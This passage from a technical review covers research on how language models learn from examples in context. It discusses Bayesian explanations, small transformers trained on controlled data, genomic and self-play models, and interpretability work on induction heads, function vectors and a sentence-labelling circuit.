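The difficulty is that prompts are strange documents. No biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and these jumps could mislead a learner about the concept. Xie and colleagues therefore need several assumptions:

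- The model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly.
- The prompt's concept is one of those in pretraining, and every concept has some prior weight.
- Separators are not much more likely under one concept than another.
- Each example starts in roughly the way that text normally continues after a separator.
- The prompt's concept doesn't make any step between hidden states, or any token, impossible.

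Bayes' rule then gives the odds of a rival concept θ against the true one after *n* examples:

$$\frac{p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\theta^* \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\; e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}$$

Here $r_n(\theta)$ is the average evidence per example for the rival, and it is negative when the examples favour the true concept. Xie and colleagues proved that if each example provides more information about the concept than the unnatural jumps obscure, every rival's odds shrink to zero as *n* grows, and the model's predictions become as accurate as possible. Longer examples provide more information, so the inputs, as well as the answers, help to identify the task.

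The theorem concerns an unlimited number of examples, where the prior doesn't affect the result as long as it gives the truth a nonzero probability. With few examples, the first fraction in the formula matters a great deal. If each example favours the truth by 2 to 1 and a rival starts out 40 times as probable, the truth needs six examples to overtake it, but no examples are needed if the truth starts out with that advantage. Xie and colleagues give a reason to expect models to learn in context, but they don't prove that a few examples are enough or that any model's prior is accurate.

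They tested the theory on small networks trained on about 10 million artificial tokens generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as predicted, but stayed flat when the pretraining data had only one concept. In-context learning also failed when the transitions between tokens were random, even though the data contained every possible transition, so variety alone was not enough.

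When Xie and colleagues gave the networks prompts based on five new concepts, the networks failed to learn them. This is task recognition without task learning. The result may not hold generally. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor and also handled kinds of function absent from pretraining.

Their results on model size are relevant to Kwon and colleagues' appeal to scale. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, accuracy was 60% for a transformer with 4 layers, 81% with 12 and 85% with 16. The two larger transformers predicted held-out text equally well, which suggests that size may help in-context learning in some way other than by improving prediction, though their difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. An LSTM, an older kind of network, reached 96% with fewer weights than any of the transformers,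 perhaps because it resembles the process that generated the data.

### Do language models follow Bayes' rule?

An exact Bayesian learner has to be consistent in ways that researchers can check. For example, updating on data it made up can't change its predictions on average, because that data adds no information. After the refusal of 25%, the human-like learner gives a 23% chance that the responder refuses 45%. Suppose it first simulates her reply to an offer of 35% and updates on the result. It simulates a refusal 54% of the time, which raises the 23% to 43%, and an acceptance 46% of the time, which lowers it to zero, so the average is still 23%.

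This is an instance of the martingale property, which applies when the order of the examples carries no information. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used the property to test six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models random data, had them generate more, and checked whether the predictions drifted.

Given 50 results from a biased coin, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common when they generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed with invented patient records written in words. In a separate check, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than it should have as the data grew. Falck and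 colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

They acknowledged that small errors build up. If a model goes wrong at 1% of steps, it has a 22% chance of at least one error in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. They concentrated on short runs for this reason, so accumulated error can explain the long coin sequences better than the failures on the bell curve. They also noticed that the largest GPT-3 did better on the coin than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4, and suggested that instruction tuning might be responsible.

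Another reply is that order often matters in ordinary text, where prices rise, arguments build and people put the important things first. An ideal predictor of text would allow for a trend even in a list of coin tosses, and could therefore fail the test. Reordering the same four examples changed the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' own networks by 10 to 40 points. The tests rule out exact Bayesian inference about data whose order doesn't matter, but they don't rule out Bayesian inference about documents.

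Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models do not perform exact Bayesian inference. They measured how much more log loss a model incurs per prediction than an ideal Bayesian learner. They first smoothed the models' probabilities slightly to avoid extreme penalties. After 256 results from a random source with two possible outcomes, the excess was only 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version.

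These figures come from long prompts, where the prior hardly matters. Losses were larger with less data. When Qwen2.5-7B had to continue pairs of numbers related by a straight line, it lost 0.39 bits with 25 pairs and 0.13 with 100. A comparison with a learner that predicts only from the frequencies so far is more relevant to few-shot learning. After one example, such a learner assigns zero probability to any outcome it hasn't seen. The language models reserved some probability for unseen outcomes, and after averaging over different orders they stayed within 0.2 bits of the Bayesian learner. They behaved roughly as if they had a prior, though here it was a prior about digits.

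Kwon and colleagues' explanation requires a model to combine sensible initial expectations with a user's examples in roughly the right proportions, but not to perform exact Bayesian inference. The evidence that models do this is less encouraging. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, studied an assistant that recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and sees after each round which one the user wanted. The user weighs price, duration, stops and departure time by a fixed formula. Without further training, Gemma-2 9B matched an ideal Bayesian learner's recommendations little more often than the one in three expected by chance.

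Fine-tuning on the users' true choices raised agreement to 69%, and fine-tuning on the ideal learner's recommendations, including its early mistakes, raised it to 84%. The comparison favours the second method, because the score measures agreement with those same recommendations. But the model's result before fine-tuning shows that pretraining doesn't guarantee this kind of inference. The users are simulated, so the test measures updating rather than expectations about people. It also builds in the normative assumption that users always choose the flight that suits them best.

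*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) treats Bayesian prediction as something transformers can learn from suitable training, not as an inherent property. *AutoElicit* (2024) checks, for each task, whether a model's predictions before and after the demonstrations fit Bayes' rule. This check requires the model's prior, which researchers can estimate by questioning the model repeatedly. Other researchers describe in-context learning as a form of gradient descent, which need not conflict with the Bayesian account, since one procedure can approximate the other's answers.

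### How the pretraining mix limits learning

Xie and colleagues assumed that the model had learned its pretraining distribution perfectly. Theorists have since studied what happens when the model has learned from a limited sample, and when people give it tasks that differ from those in the sample.

Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, studied how much of the pretraining mix consists of unusual tasks. They found that heavier-tailed distributions, which put more weight far from the centre, make it easier to identify the right task from a prompt when that task is unlike most of those in pretraining.

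The threshold example shows why. If we quadruple the human-like learner's weight on each threshold above 50%, from 0.005 to 0.02, and scale the others down to match, its predictions for the 60% person improve. After she has refused 25% and 45%, the predicted chance that she refuses 55% is 40% instead of 13%. Predictions for typical people get only slightly worse. After one refusal of 25%, the predicted chance of refusing 45% rises from 23% to 30%.

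But a network has to learn its tasks from data before it can choose among them. Azizian and Hasan proved that a heavier-tailed distribution of tasks weakens the guarantee on how well a network will do on new tasks, especially if it has trained on few, because a limited sample covers extreme tasks badly. They checked these predictions on numerical problems, such as random processes that drift back towards an average, so applying them to human preferences is an extrapolation.

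*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact error of a simplified attention model that learns linear relationships from examples. Part of the error depends on how closely the directions in which tasks vary match between pretraining and testing. Training on a greater variety of tasks steadily reduces the error when the match is good, but can increase it when the match is poor. A measure of this match also predicted how well ordinary transformers performed on the same problem.

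Letey and colleagues also found that pretraining on exactly the tasks a model will later face is not always best. An ideal Bayesian learner can do no better on average than to use the true distribution of people as its prior. But a network trained on limited data may do better with a different mix of pretraining tasks, so even perfectly representative text about people wouldn't guarantee the fastest learning about any one person.

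## Small models trained on controlled data

The theory predicts how different pretraining data should affect in-context learning, but researchers would find this hard to test by changing a large language model's data. Pretraining one many times would cost too much, and the text is so mixed that nobody could cleanly remove, say, everything about bargaining. Researchers therefore train small networks from scratch on data they generate themselves. A small network takes hours to train, so they can train hundreds and change one property of the data at a time. The drawback is that the tasks are very simple.

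### Which data produce in-context learning

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) looked at two statistical features of ordinary text. Words are bursty, meaning a rare name may be missing from most documents and then appear ten times in one. Word frequencies also have a long tail, with a few very common words and many rare ones.

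Chan and colleagues built these features into a task without language. Each training sequence had eight pictures of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth picture whose label the network had to predict. The pictures came from Omniglot, a collection of about 1,600 characters from 50 alphabets. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels in its weights. In bursty sequences, where the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, the network could instead copy the label from the context.

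To measure in-context learning, the researchers showed the network new characters with arbitrary labels, so memory could not help. Guessing between the two labels in the context would score 50%. To measure memory, they used familiar characters and left the right label out of the context. More burstiness improved in-context learning and weakened memory. Adding more characters, or more variation between drawings of the same character, also favoured in-context learning. A network could do both well when a few characters were common and many were rare, as with words.

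Recurrent networks of similar size, including LSTMs, did not learn in context from these data. But an LSTM did better than every transformer in Xie and colleagues' experiments, so how much the architecture matters seems to depend on the task.

Human writing is bursty and long-tailed, so these results help explain why training on it produces in-context learning. But both features concern how often things recur, so a catalogue of machine parts could have them too. A network trained on that catalogue would learn nothing about what people want.

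### Learning a function from examples

Copying a label is a very limited kind of learning. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) tested whether a transformer could work out a numerical rule. Each input *x* was a list of 20 random numbers, and each output $y = w \cdot x$ was the sum of those numbers after each was multiplied by a hidden weight. They drew new weights *w* for every prompt and trained the transformer to predict each output from the pairs before it.

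Twenty examples are just enough to determine 20 unknown weights. As examples were added, the transformer's error fell almost as fast as that of least squares, the standard method for fitting such a rule. After 40 examples it was below 0.001, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Memorisation could not explain this accuracy, because using the closest of the roughly 32 million sets of weights used in training would leave an error of around 0.2.

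They trained another transformer on rules in which only 3 of the 20 weights were nonzero. It needed fewer examples than least squares and did about as well as Lasso, a method designed for such cases. Its training data had given it the expectation that most weights are zero, which partly made up for having fewer examples. In Kwon and colleagues' explanation, expectations about people play the same role.

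### Does the transformer run gradient descent?

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, measures the network's error and then shifts its weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that an attention head can do the same calculation on the examples in a prompt without changing its own weights.

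Take a linear rule $w \cdot x$ that starts with every weight at zero. Its error on *n* examples is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

One step of gradient descent with step size η gives new weights, and therefore a prediction for a new input *x*:

$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,x_i \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat{y} = w_1 \cdot x = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

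An attention head forms a query $q$ at the current position and compares it with a key $k_i$ at each earlier position. It then adds up the values $v_i$ from those positions, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query. In linear attention, a simplified version, the weight is just the product of the key and the query:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$$

If the query is *x*, each key is $x_i$, and each value is $\eta y_i/n$, then the output is exactly the prediction after one step of gradient descent.

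Suppose the rule is to double the input, the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new input is 3. With a step size of 0.2, the first step of gradient descent moves the weight *w* from 0 to 1, so the prediction is 3, but the right answer is 6. A second step would give 4.5 and a third 5.25. A network with more layers can take more steps. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on such problems, its predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step. Deeper networks predicted more accurately than ordinary gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps.

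Prior knowledge can affect this process by changing the starting point. If most rules in pretraining had multiplied by about 2, the network might start with *w* at 1.8 instead of 0, and the same single step would give 5.7.

The match is exact only for linear attention. Ordinary transformers also apply softmax, a function that makes the attention weights positive and add up to 1. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compared trained transformers with several known algorithms. They proved that a transformer can carry out gradient descent and solve ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. In their experiments, shallow networks behaved most like a single step of gradient descent, and deeper ones behaved more like ridge regression or least squares.

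When the examples were noisy, the larger networks behaved like ridge regression with the penalty that Bayes' rule gives for that amount of noise, which also fits the Bayesian account. Researchers still disagree about whether the procedure is gradient descent. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that transformers approach the answer faster than gradient descent could, so they must use a method that also uses the curvature of the error.

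These experiments show that attention can implement a learning algorithm. They are weak evidence about what a large language model does with a user's examples, because the networks were trained only on the kind of problem they were tested on.

### Sticking to known tasks or going beyond them

Garg and colleagues gave their network a new rule for every prompt, but real pretraining data contain a limited number of tasks. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) fixed the list of rules in advance and varied its length from 2 to about a million. Each rule had 8 weights, and each prompt had 16 slightly noisy examples.

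They compared the transformer with two ideal learners. One has a prior that covers only the rules on the list. The other is ridge regression, whose prior covers every possible set of weights. With up to about 16,000 rules, the transformer behaved as if only the listed rules existed, and it failed on new ones. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, it began to solve new problems about as well as ridge regression.

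This is surprising because the learner restricted to the list is still the best possible one for the training data, and the transformer generalised because it failed to match that learner. A transformer trained on a short list can't learn what lies outside it, just as the flat learner couldn't learn the responder who refuses even numbers of dollars, but enough variety in the list can let the transformer generalise beyond it.

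Variety depends on how different the tasks are from each other, as well as how many there are. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied this difference in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*. They used rules with 10 weights and treated each rule as a point on a sphere. They trained each network only on rules within a certain angle of a chosen pole, then tested it on the whole sphere. Networks trained on rules up to about 120° from the pole, or 135° when the examples were noisy, did almost equally well everywhere. Networks trained on a narrower range did worse outside that range.

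At 120°, the training region covers about 94% of the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions, but the rules at the opposite pole are still 60° from any rule in training. An ideal Bayesian learner with a prior limited to the training region could at best pick the nearest rule inside it, and the transformers do better than that.

Networks trained within about 90° of the pole were more accurate than least squares when given only a few examples of a rule from their own training region. The most narrowly trained network, trained within 15°, became less accurate than least squares once it had many examples.

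Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks to compare the effects of the number of rules and their spread. Networks trained on too few rules failed on new ones even inside the training region, while those trained on enough rules with too little spread succeeded only inside it. Changing the number of layers did not move the 120° boundary. Other researchers have found less generalisation. For example, Hill and colleagues reported that transformers failed on linear rules at right angles to every rule in their training data.

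### In-context learning that fades

A network can also lose the ability to learn in context. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks for much longer on a version of the Omniglot task in which the network could get the right label either by memorising it or by copying it from the context. In-context learning appeared and then disappeared as the networks came to rely on labels stored in their weights. The training error kept falling throughout, so it did not reveal the loss. Penalising large weights seemed to help the ability last.

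In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) offer an explanation that also covers why the number of tasks matters. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of *K* Markov chains. Each chain has ten states and a table giving the probability of each next state based only on the current one.

A network can predict the next state by counting what has followed the current state so far in the sequence. This works for any chain. It can also work out which of the *K* chains produced the sequence and use the table for that chain stored in its weights. Recognising the chain requires a shorter sequence, but works only for chains the network has memorised. Gibson and colleagues found that the strategy depended on *K*:

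| Number of chains in training | What the network ends up doing |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Recognises the training chains and fails on new ones |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Learns to count and handles new chains, then gradually switches to recognising the training chains |
| Above about 7,000 | Counts, and keeps handling new chains |

The lower boundary depends on whether the network learns to count before it memorises the chains. The time needed to learn to count hardly depends on *K*, while memorising takes longer when there are more chains. At *K* = 94, some of 64 networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned to count, and the others never did. Slowing down learning in the counting circuit roughly doubled the boundary, and speeding up memorising by giving the network each chain's identity raised it about tenfold.

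The upper boundary seems to depend on how many tables a network can store and retrieve. Below it, recognition eventually predicts the training chains better than the general ability does, so further training favours recognition and the general ability fades. Gibson and colleagues interpret this as a form of overfitting, which may also account for Singh and colleagues' result. The estimate of 7,000 is less certain than 94, because Gibson and colleagues extrapolated it from how long the general ability took to fade with smaller sets. A different measure gave about 5,000.

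The two strategies also use different parts of the network. Counting relies on an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves the states that followed them. For recognition, the network averages information from the whole sequence into a summary that indicates which chain produced it. When the researchers replaced this summary with one from another chain's sequence, the network's predictions matched the other chain.

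A language model could likewise recognise a user as a familiar kind of person or learn the rule she follows from the examples alone. A test that measures only whether the model succeeds can't distinguish between the two.

### In-context learning from DNA

Most of these networks were trained on sequences that looked like prompts, each a series of examples of one task. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, consider the in-context learning this produces different from the kind that emerges when a model is trained only to predict natural data. They tested whether the second kind could emerge without human language, using Evo2, a family of models that other researchers had trained to predict the next nucleotide in DNA. The largest has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides.

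Their tasks were 100 rules for transforming eight-digit strings of ones and zeros, such as flipping every digit, reversing the order, or filling the string with whichever digit was more common. For each trial, they replaced the ones and zeros with two random nucleotides. If A stood for 0 and C for 1, an example of the flipping rule would be ACACCCAA followed by CACAAACC. They gave the same rules, with random digits instead of nucleotides, to base models from the Qwen3 family, which had been trained on text. An answer counted as correct only if the whole string was right.

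| Model | 1 example | 8 examples | 32 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo2, 1 billion weights | 13.1% | 18.2% | 23.8% | 30.8% |
| Evo2, 7 billion | 14.5% | 22.6% | 29.8% | 41.0% |
| Evo2, 40 billion | 15.0% | 21.6% | 28.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 13.1% | 16.4% | 20.4% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.5% | 19.6% | 27.9% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 14.0% | 20.6% | 25.5% | 33.8% |

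Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples doubled. Much of the one-example score comes from easy answers, since about a quarter of the correct outputs were all ones or all zeros. The gains with more examples are more informative, because a strategy of always repeating the most common output in the prompt did not improve with more examples. The largest Evo2 model was clearly better than that strategy from 16 examples onwards.

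The comparison does not establish that Evo2 is a better learner than Qwen3. Long runs of a few repeated symbols are common in DNA but rare in text. The largest Qwen3 model scored only 12.5% on copying the input unchanged, although the Qwen3 base models easily learn to copy when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. Each score for a single rule comes from only eight trials.

When Breslow and colleagues kept the rules the same but wrote the tasks with actual ones and zeros, Qwen3's performance rose sharply. They attribute this to strings of ones and zeros that the model had seen in pretraining. This is some of the clearest evidence that prior knowledge can help a language model learn from examples, though the knowledge is not about people.

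They also tested the 7-billion-weight Evo2 model on a real problem in biology, deciding whether a stretch of human DNA is a promoter, a region that helps start the reading of a gene. Each example in the prompt had an arbitrary label made of nucleotides. Guessing would score 50%, and the model scored 48.2% with one example, 63.6% with 16 and 68.6% with 256. When they shuffled the labels of the 16 examples, accuracy fell to 50.2%, so the model was using the pairing of sequences and labels.

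By the standard that matters for Kwon and colleagues' claim, Evo2 learns slowly. With 4 examples, its largest version got 17.6% of the strings right, and it needed 128 to reach 41%. An ideal learner that knew the list of 100 rules could usually identify the right one from a handful of examples. Evo2 could learn in context, but it had no prior that let it learn the rule from so few examples.

### In-context learning from self-made data

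Unlike Evo2, which trained on data from the natural world, the transformers in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) trained without any outside data. Two networks, a generator and a learner, start with random weights. The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language, and a computer runs them to produce sequences of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). The learner trains to predict each next byte.

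The researchers rewarded the generator for programs whose output would change the learner's weights in the direction they had been moving over the second half of training so far. Sequences that the learner has mastered barely change its weights, and random noise changes them in unrelated directions, so neither should earn much reward. Rewarding sequences for being hard to predict would have favoured noise, which teaches the learner nothing.

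They then gave the learner six tasks with examples in the prompt: adding two numbers, finding the largest of several numbers, finding the smallest, reversing a string, looking up pairs in a list, and keeping track of a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. Each addition example is a zero followed by two numbers and their sum, such as 0, 5, 9, 14, with totals wrapping round after 255. With enough examples, the learner was almost always right at reversing strings, looking up pairs and tracking the stack.

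The model's answers to addition problems show how it learned from the examples. With no examples, it output bytes that were common in its training data. After a few, it copied numbers from the prompt, and then its predictions became much less certain. From about four examples it got the lower half of the sum's binary digits right, and by eight it got the upper half right too.

Structured data alone did not produce this range of abilities. Cowsik and colleagues trained some comparison networks on programs drawn at random from the same language and others on sequences from randomly generated grammars. Training on the random programs produced little sign of in-context learning. Training on the grammars produced a network that was good at looking up pairs but weak at the other five tasks. The generator's changing selection of material seems to have mattered.

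The learner also predicted natural data better as the researchers used more computing power. To explain this, Cowsik and colleagues suggest that a model learns both universal structure, such as copying and repetition, which occurs in many kinds of sequence, and contingent information, which consists of facts about a particular world.

In their formula, the prediction error is a fixed minimum plus three terms. The first term shrinks as the model grows, the second as the data supply more contingent information, and the third as the data supply more universal structure. Each term falls as a power of its quantity, so every doubling of the quantity cuts the term by the same proportion. Self-play can supply more universal structure but no contingent information.

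On this account, much of in-context learning counts as universal structure, while the knowledge that people refuse insulting offers is contingent. The formula is a proposed interpretation that fits the results, but the experiments did not measure the two quantities separately. It is also consistent with how little the learners knew about text. In one comparison, a combination of four networks with a million weights each scored 5.34 bits per byte on web pages. Lower is better, and blind guessing scores 8.

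All the networks had fewer than 25 million weights and could take in only about 4,000 bytes at once. The researchers never trained them on web text or DNA, but they used prediction scores on both to choose settings such as the learning rate, so the experiment was not completely free of natural data.

### Learning in context without knowing about people

Evo2 and the self-play learner both improved when given examples, though neither was trained on text about people. This is more direct evidence than GPT-3's letter puzzles that in-context learning does not require knowledge of people. A network can also have knowledge without being able to learn in context. Late in training, Singh and colleagues' networks could still label the characters they were trained on but could no longer learn new labels from the prompt.

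The experiments with sparse rules, narrow training regions and Markov chains all still support the general logic of Kwon and colleagues' explanation, because a learner with suitable expectations needed fewer examples. But the researchers always tested the learner on the same kind of task that had formed those expectations. A user's wishes may not match what a language model has picked up from its training text.

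The small models, and Evo2 despite its size, also lack the breadth of large language models. None of them could read an explanation in English or interpret a request for a "considerate" negotiator. Learning that kind of preference from three examples may depend on knowledge of people, even if learning to add does not.

Cowsik and colleagues' work suggests a way to test this. They also used a self-play network as the starting point for ordinary training on text, images and sound, and it learned faster than a network with random weights. Researchers could continue training one copy of such a network on writing about people and another on technical manuals, then compare how many examples each needs to learn a user's negotiating style. Copies with 25 million weights probably couldn't follow the negotiation, so the test would need much larger networks.

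## Inside trained models: the parts that carry out in-context learning

Researchers can test whether a language model is recognising a task or learning it by changing something inside the model while it processes a prompt and measuring how the answer changes. If the examples and the model's prior knowledge affect the answer through different parts of the network, this method could also separate their effects, which Kwon and colleagues' experiments could not do.

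### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means switching off part of a model. To ablate an attention head, researchers usually replace its output with its average output over many prompts, so that it carries no information about the current prompt. If the model then does worse, the head was contributing to its performance. Any damage can make a model worse, so researchers also ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison.

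Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the label on one example. Researchers run the model on both and copy some of its internal numbers, called activations, from one run into the same place in the other. If copying a head's output moves the answer towards the one from the run it was copied from, the head carries information about the difference between the prompts, and the rest of the model uses that information.

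### Induction heads

The best-known component that researchers have found this way is the induction head, which Gibson and colleagues' small networks used for counting. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate it with the words "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two heads in different layers make "sat" a likely next word:

1. In the earlier layer, a head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "sat" now contains a record that "cat" came just before.
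2. In the later layer, the induction head starts from the last "cat" and looks for positions whose previous token was "cat". It gives most of its weight to "sat".
3. It copies "sat" to the end of the text, which raises the probability that the model outputs "sat" next.

Induction heads work even when the words did not appear together in the training data. Olsson and colleagues identified these heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. They proposed that looser versions, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, carry out most in-context learning in large models.

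The researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose suddenly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A nat is a unit of log probability, and a gain of 0.4 nats makes the correct token about 1.5 times as probable. Induction heads formed during the same period. Models with one layer, where no head can use another's output, showed neither this rise nor induction heads until the researchers altered the attention so that a single head could do both steps.

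In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the measured effect. Olsson and colleagues had no such tests for their largest models, where the evidence was mainly that the two changes happened together, so they called the wider hypothesis preliminary.

Later work made the timing more predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that if each update of the weights uses *B* passages of *C* tokens, induction heads begin to form after about

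$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

training tokens. For 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, that is about 46 million. The formula fits models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and the size of the model makes no significant difference.

Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. They did not form when only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair of tokens, or when passages were 16 tokens long or shorter.

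Theory does not yet fully match these measurements. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified network on a minimal task and found that the training time needed for induction heads to form grows with the square of the passage length. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments on real text, longer passages reduced the number of updates needed, probably because each update covered more text.

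### Heads that carry a summary of the task

An induction head can repeat a word from the prompt, but many few-shot tasks have answers that don't appear there. After "hot → cold" and "tall → short", for example, the right answer for "early" is "late". In 2023, Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues independently found that certain heads produce a compact list of numbers that summarizes the task. Hendel's group called it a task vector, and Todd's group called it a function vector. When researchers add this vector to a model's activations, the model can do the task without any demonstrations.

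Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used Todd and colleagues' method to find the heads responsible. They recorded each head's average output over prompts with ten examples of a task. Then they shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task properly, and put the head's average output back in. The head's score is how much this helps:

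$$S(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar{a}$ is the average output of head *a*, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's score for the correct answer *y*.

A function vector presumably specifies which task the rest of the model should do, while the knowledge needed to do it stays in the weights. This looks like task recognition, and it resembles the summary that Gibson and colleagues' networks used to recognise a chain.

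Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both kinds, and in the other five the two top groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. But heads of each kind also tended to score fairly high as the other kind, so an experiment that removes one kind can easily damage the other.

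To avoid this, they removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, few-shot accuracy then fell about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads lowered accuracy much more. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

These results are compatible with most of what Olsson and colleagues observed, because the two groups measured different things. When Yin and Steinhardt used the comparison of the 500th and 50th tokens, induction heads had more effect than function-vector heads in models above 345 million weights. That measure covers everything that makes later text easier to predict, including repeated names, while Kwon and colleagues' claim is about learning a task from examples. Induction heads may still help a model acquire this ability, since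 many became function-vector heads during training and no function-vector heads became induction heads.

### A circuit for labelling sentences

Neither discovery explains how a model gets from a set of examples to an answer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced the whole process for one simple task in three base models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The prompt contains sentences with arbitrary labels, "bar" for complaints such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" and "foo" for pleasant sentences such as "A gorgeous evening with old friends". The model then labels a new sentence, "I would not go back to that place", as "bar".

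The model does this by storing, at the position of each label, both the label and the class of the sentence before it (here, pleasant or unpleasant). About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class there. At the end of the prompt, the model computes the class of the new sentence. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare this class with those stored at the labels and copy the labels that match. The readers work like induction heads, except that they match sentences of the same class instead of identical tokens.

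Patching supports this account. Gao and Gao scored each answer by its margin, the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. At a margin of 2 nats, the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one. In Qwen, replacing an example's sentence with one of the opposite class, while keeping the label, lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. Patching only what the upper layers use from the label positions reproduced about four fifths of that drop. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by 0.08 nats, so the model was using the sentence's class rather than its particular words.

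The readers need a signal to copy labels. Sixteen heads in Qwen's early layers contribute to this signal by detecting whether any label has appeared twice. Without it, the readers put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six.

Gao and Gao suggest that a model needs this control because most text contains no demonstrations, so copying labels would usually be a mistake. When they tested this by training small transformers from scratch, the signal appeared only when the training data included prompts without repeated labels in which copying a label gave the wrong answer. This helps explain how such a mechanism could arise, although these networks were far simpler than a language model.

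Another 24 heads in Qwen, the "brakes", lower the probability of whichever label came last. The readers favour recent examples, and the brakes largely cancel this. When Gao and Gao removed the brakes, the margin nearly tripled, rising by 1.39 nats, but the model became biased towards the most recent label. Removing 24 random heads from the same layers raised the margin by only 0.22 nats. Removing 20 readers lowered it by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads had almost no effect.

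Many heads take part because each has little influence on the output. No head in Qwen directly added more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires contributions from at least seven heads. Removing any single reader made little difference.

### How much the circuit explains

Gao and Gao chose the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on new ones, which reduces the risk that the heads mattered only by chance in the first set. When they changed an example's class, about 60% of the effect on Qwen's answer passed through the twenty strongest readers. In Llama the share was roughly half, and in SmolLM3 it was the whole effect.

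They also tested whether the heads they had identified were enough. At the final position, they kept 79 of Qwen's 1,152 heads and replaced the outputs of the rest with either an average or their outputs on another prompt. The model retained about 60% of its margin. Further searches expanded the set to 189 heads, which gave a larger margin than the intact model because the replaced heads had, on balance, pushed the output away from the right answer. This is good evidence that the set is sufficient for the last stage, but the set includes about a sixth of the model's heads, and the computation at earlier positions was left intact in all these tests.

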